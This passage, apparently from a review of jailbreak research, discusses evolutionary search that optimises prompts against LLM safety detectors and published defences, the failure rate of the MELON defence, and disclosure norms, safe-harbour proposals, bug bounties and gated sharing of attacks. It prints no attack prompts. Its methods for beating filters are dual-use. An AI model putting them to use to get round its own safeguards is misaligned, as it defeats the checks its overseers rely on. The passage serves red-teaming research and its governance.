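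Evolutionary search makes the problem worse because it can use a detector directly in the fitness function. Nasr and colleagues did this when they tested filters, giving the search each detector's decision and confidence score. Qi and colleagues have released their trained guard, so an attacker can now run millions of candidates against a private copy without being noticed. An attacker can also add a published defensive prompt to a similar open model and optimise against the combination.

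Nasr and colleagues nevertheless urge people who design defences to release their code and make the defences easy for others to attack. Their test of MELON supports this advice. Hiding MELON's design from the search helped, but the defence still failed three times out of four, which is too often for it to be of much use.

A company can get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the design and a research version of a filter while keeping the weights of its production filter private. Outsiders could find general weaknesses, and attackers would have to query the live service to adapt their prompts. This makes sense only if the design has first held up under open testing. Otherwise, keeping the weights secret hides the problem that Nasr and colleagues describe.

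### Disclosure rules and safe harbour

Researchers who want to act responsibly have had little clear guidance. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Expectations also varied widely on whether to notify a company before publication and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

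They proposed that companies make two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they followed the company's disclosure policy. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let universities or nonprofit organisations approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent way to appeal suspensions.

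The technical part matters especially for evolutionary search because a search sends thousands of harmful requests that fail, which looks just like an attack. If the provider kept closing accounts, an honest researcher might need hundreds of them to finish a large search, and opening that many would look even more suspicious. Without an exemption, monitoring that works well against attackers will also stop independent tests of the model, and only the provider and its chosen partners will be able to run large searches.

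Longpre and colleagues cite 2022 guidelines from the US Department of Justice under which prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, defined as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. Getting a chatbot to write hateful text may not count as finding a security flaw, so Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any behaviour a company's usage policy forbids. The guidelines apply only to prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account.

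Bug bounties give researchers an approved way to report some jailbreaks, but their scope can be narrow. OpenAI's permanent biology programme, for example, pays only for universal jailbreaks in that subject, so a researcher whose search finds prompts that elicit help with fraud or malware would need to report them through another channel.

When withheld material is shared on request, somebody has to decide who qualifies. *ADVERSA* and *Involuntary In-Context Learning* offer it to suitable researchers, and MLCommons has its trusted reviewers. Longpre and colleagues describe how cautious researchers share sensitive findings only with close contacts, so others cannot reproduce the work. They also report a strong impression that personal connections affect who gets into companies' own access programmes. They propose independent bodies to approve accounts, and these bodies could also decide who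 may see withheld attacks, which would be fairer than leaving the choice to each author.

The differences between the 2026 papers suggest that researchers still don't share a standard. Ethics statements could at least be more exact. Sun and Karafili write that they "promptly communicated" their findings to every provider, which leaves unclear whether the companies heard before or after publication. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* gives the date, 21 January 2026, names the four companies, and says the process was still under way when the authors submitted it.
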